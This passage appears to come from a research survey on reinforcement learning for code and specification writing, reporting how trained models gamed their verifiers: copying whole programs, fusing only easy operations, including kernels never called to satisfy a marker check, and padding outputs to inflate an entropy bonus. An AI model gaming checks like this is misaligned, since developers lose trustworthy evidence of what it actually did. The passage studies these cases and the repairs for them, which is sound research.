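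The Qwen Team argues from cases like this that any fixed reward will fail as models improve. The work on GPU kernels partly supports this, since in two cases a check that stopped one shortcut left another available. Kevin's smaller model copied whole programs, while its larger one used a subtler shortcut and fused only the easy operations. Models trained with AutoTriton's check for a marker learned to include kernels that they never called.

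Cheating also becomes less necessary as models become more capable. Baronio and colleagues chose a stronger model partly for this reason, since a model that can write correct kernels does not depend on copies for its reward. Helff and colleagues found far fewer shortcuts in GPT-5 than in its smallest version on the hardest train tasks. Improvement therefore does not always lead to more hacking. The effect depends on whether the model gets better at the task faster than at finding faults in the verifier, and on whether the developer keeps making the tasks harder.

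Developers can close some shortcuts without changing the reward, by removing access to published fixes and running the submitted program where it cannot change the tests or the software that scores it. They have to find others by reading successful programs during training. For example, a developer who sees many programs with tiny kernels can start measuring how much work those kernels do, as Liu and colleagues did.

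### Repairs for cheating do not restore variety

A stricter verifier changes which programs earn reward but does not make the model try more of them. Yan and colleagues tested this by sampling many specifications per program from models trained with the stricter reward. Without an incentive for variety, training did not raise the share of programs with at least one strong specification above the original model's share in 16 attempts. A KL penalty alone did not change this. An entropy bonus raised the share in 128 attempts above the original model's, and adding the KL penalty raised it slightly further.

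Baronio and colleagues found similar evidence in Kevin, where they trained one model to write each kernel in a single try and another to revise its kernels over several tries. With more attempts per task, the second model kept finding faster kernels, while the first levelled off. Because both models had the same checks for cheating, the difference came from how they were trained rather than from the strictness of the verifier.

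Rewards for variety can also be exploited. The entropy bonus in *Re:Form* made training unstable and led the model to keep writing after it had finished the program. The model did this in about 80% of outputs, up from about 1% before reinforcement learning. The extra text could raise the measured entropy without adding a new specification.

The two kinds of repair can work together. With the strength reward, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, the 14-billion-parameter *Re:Form* model wrote a strong specification in 53.9% of single attempts, slightly below the 55.3% it reached with the strength reward alone. Improving the verifier first makes sense, because diversity rewards and replay will otherwise help preserve any cheats it accepts.
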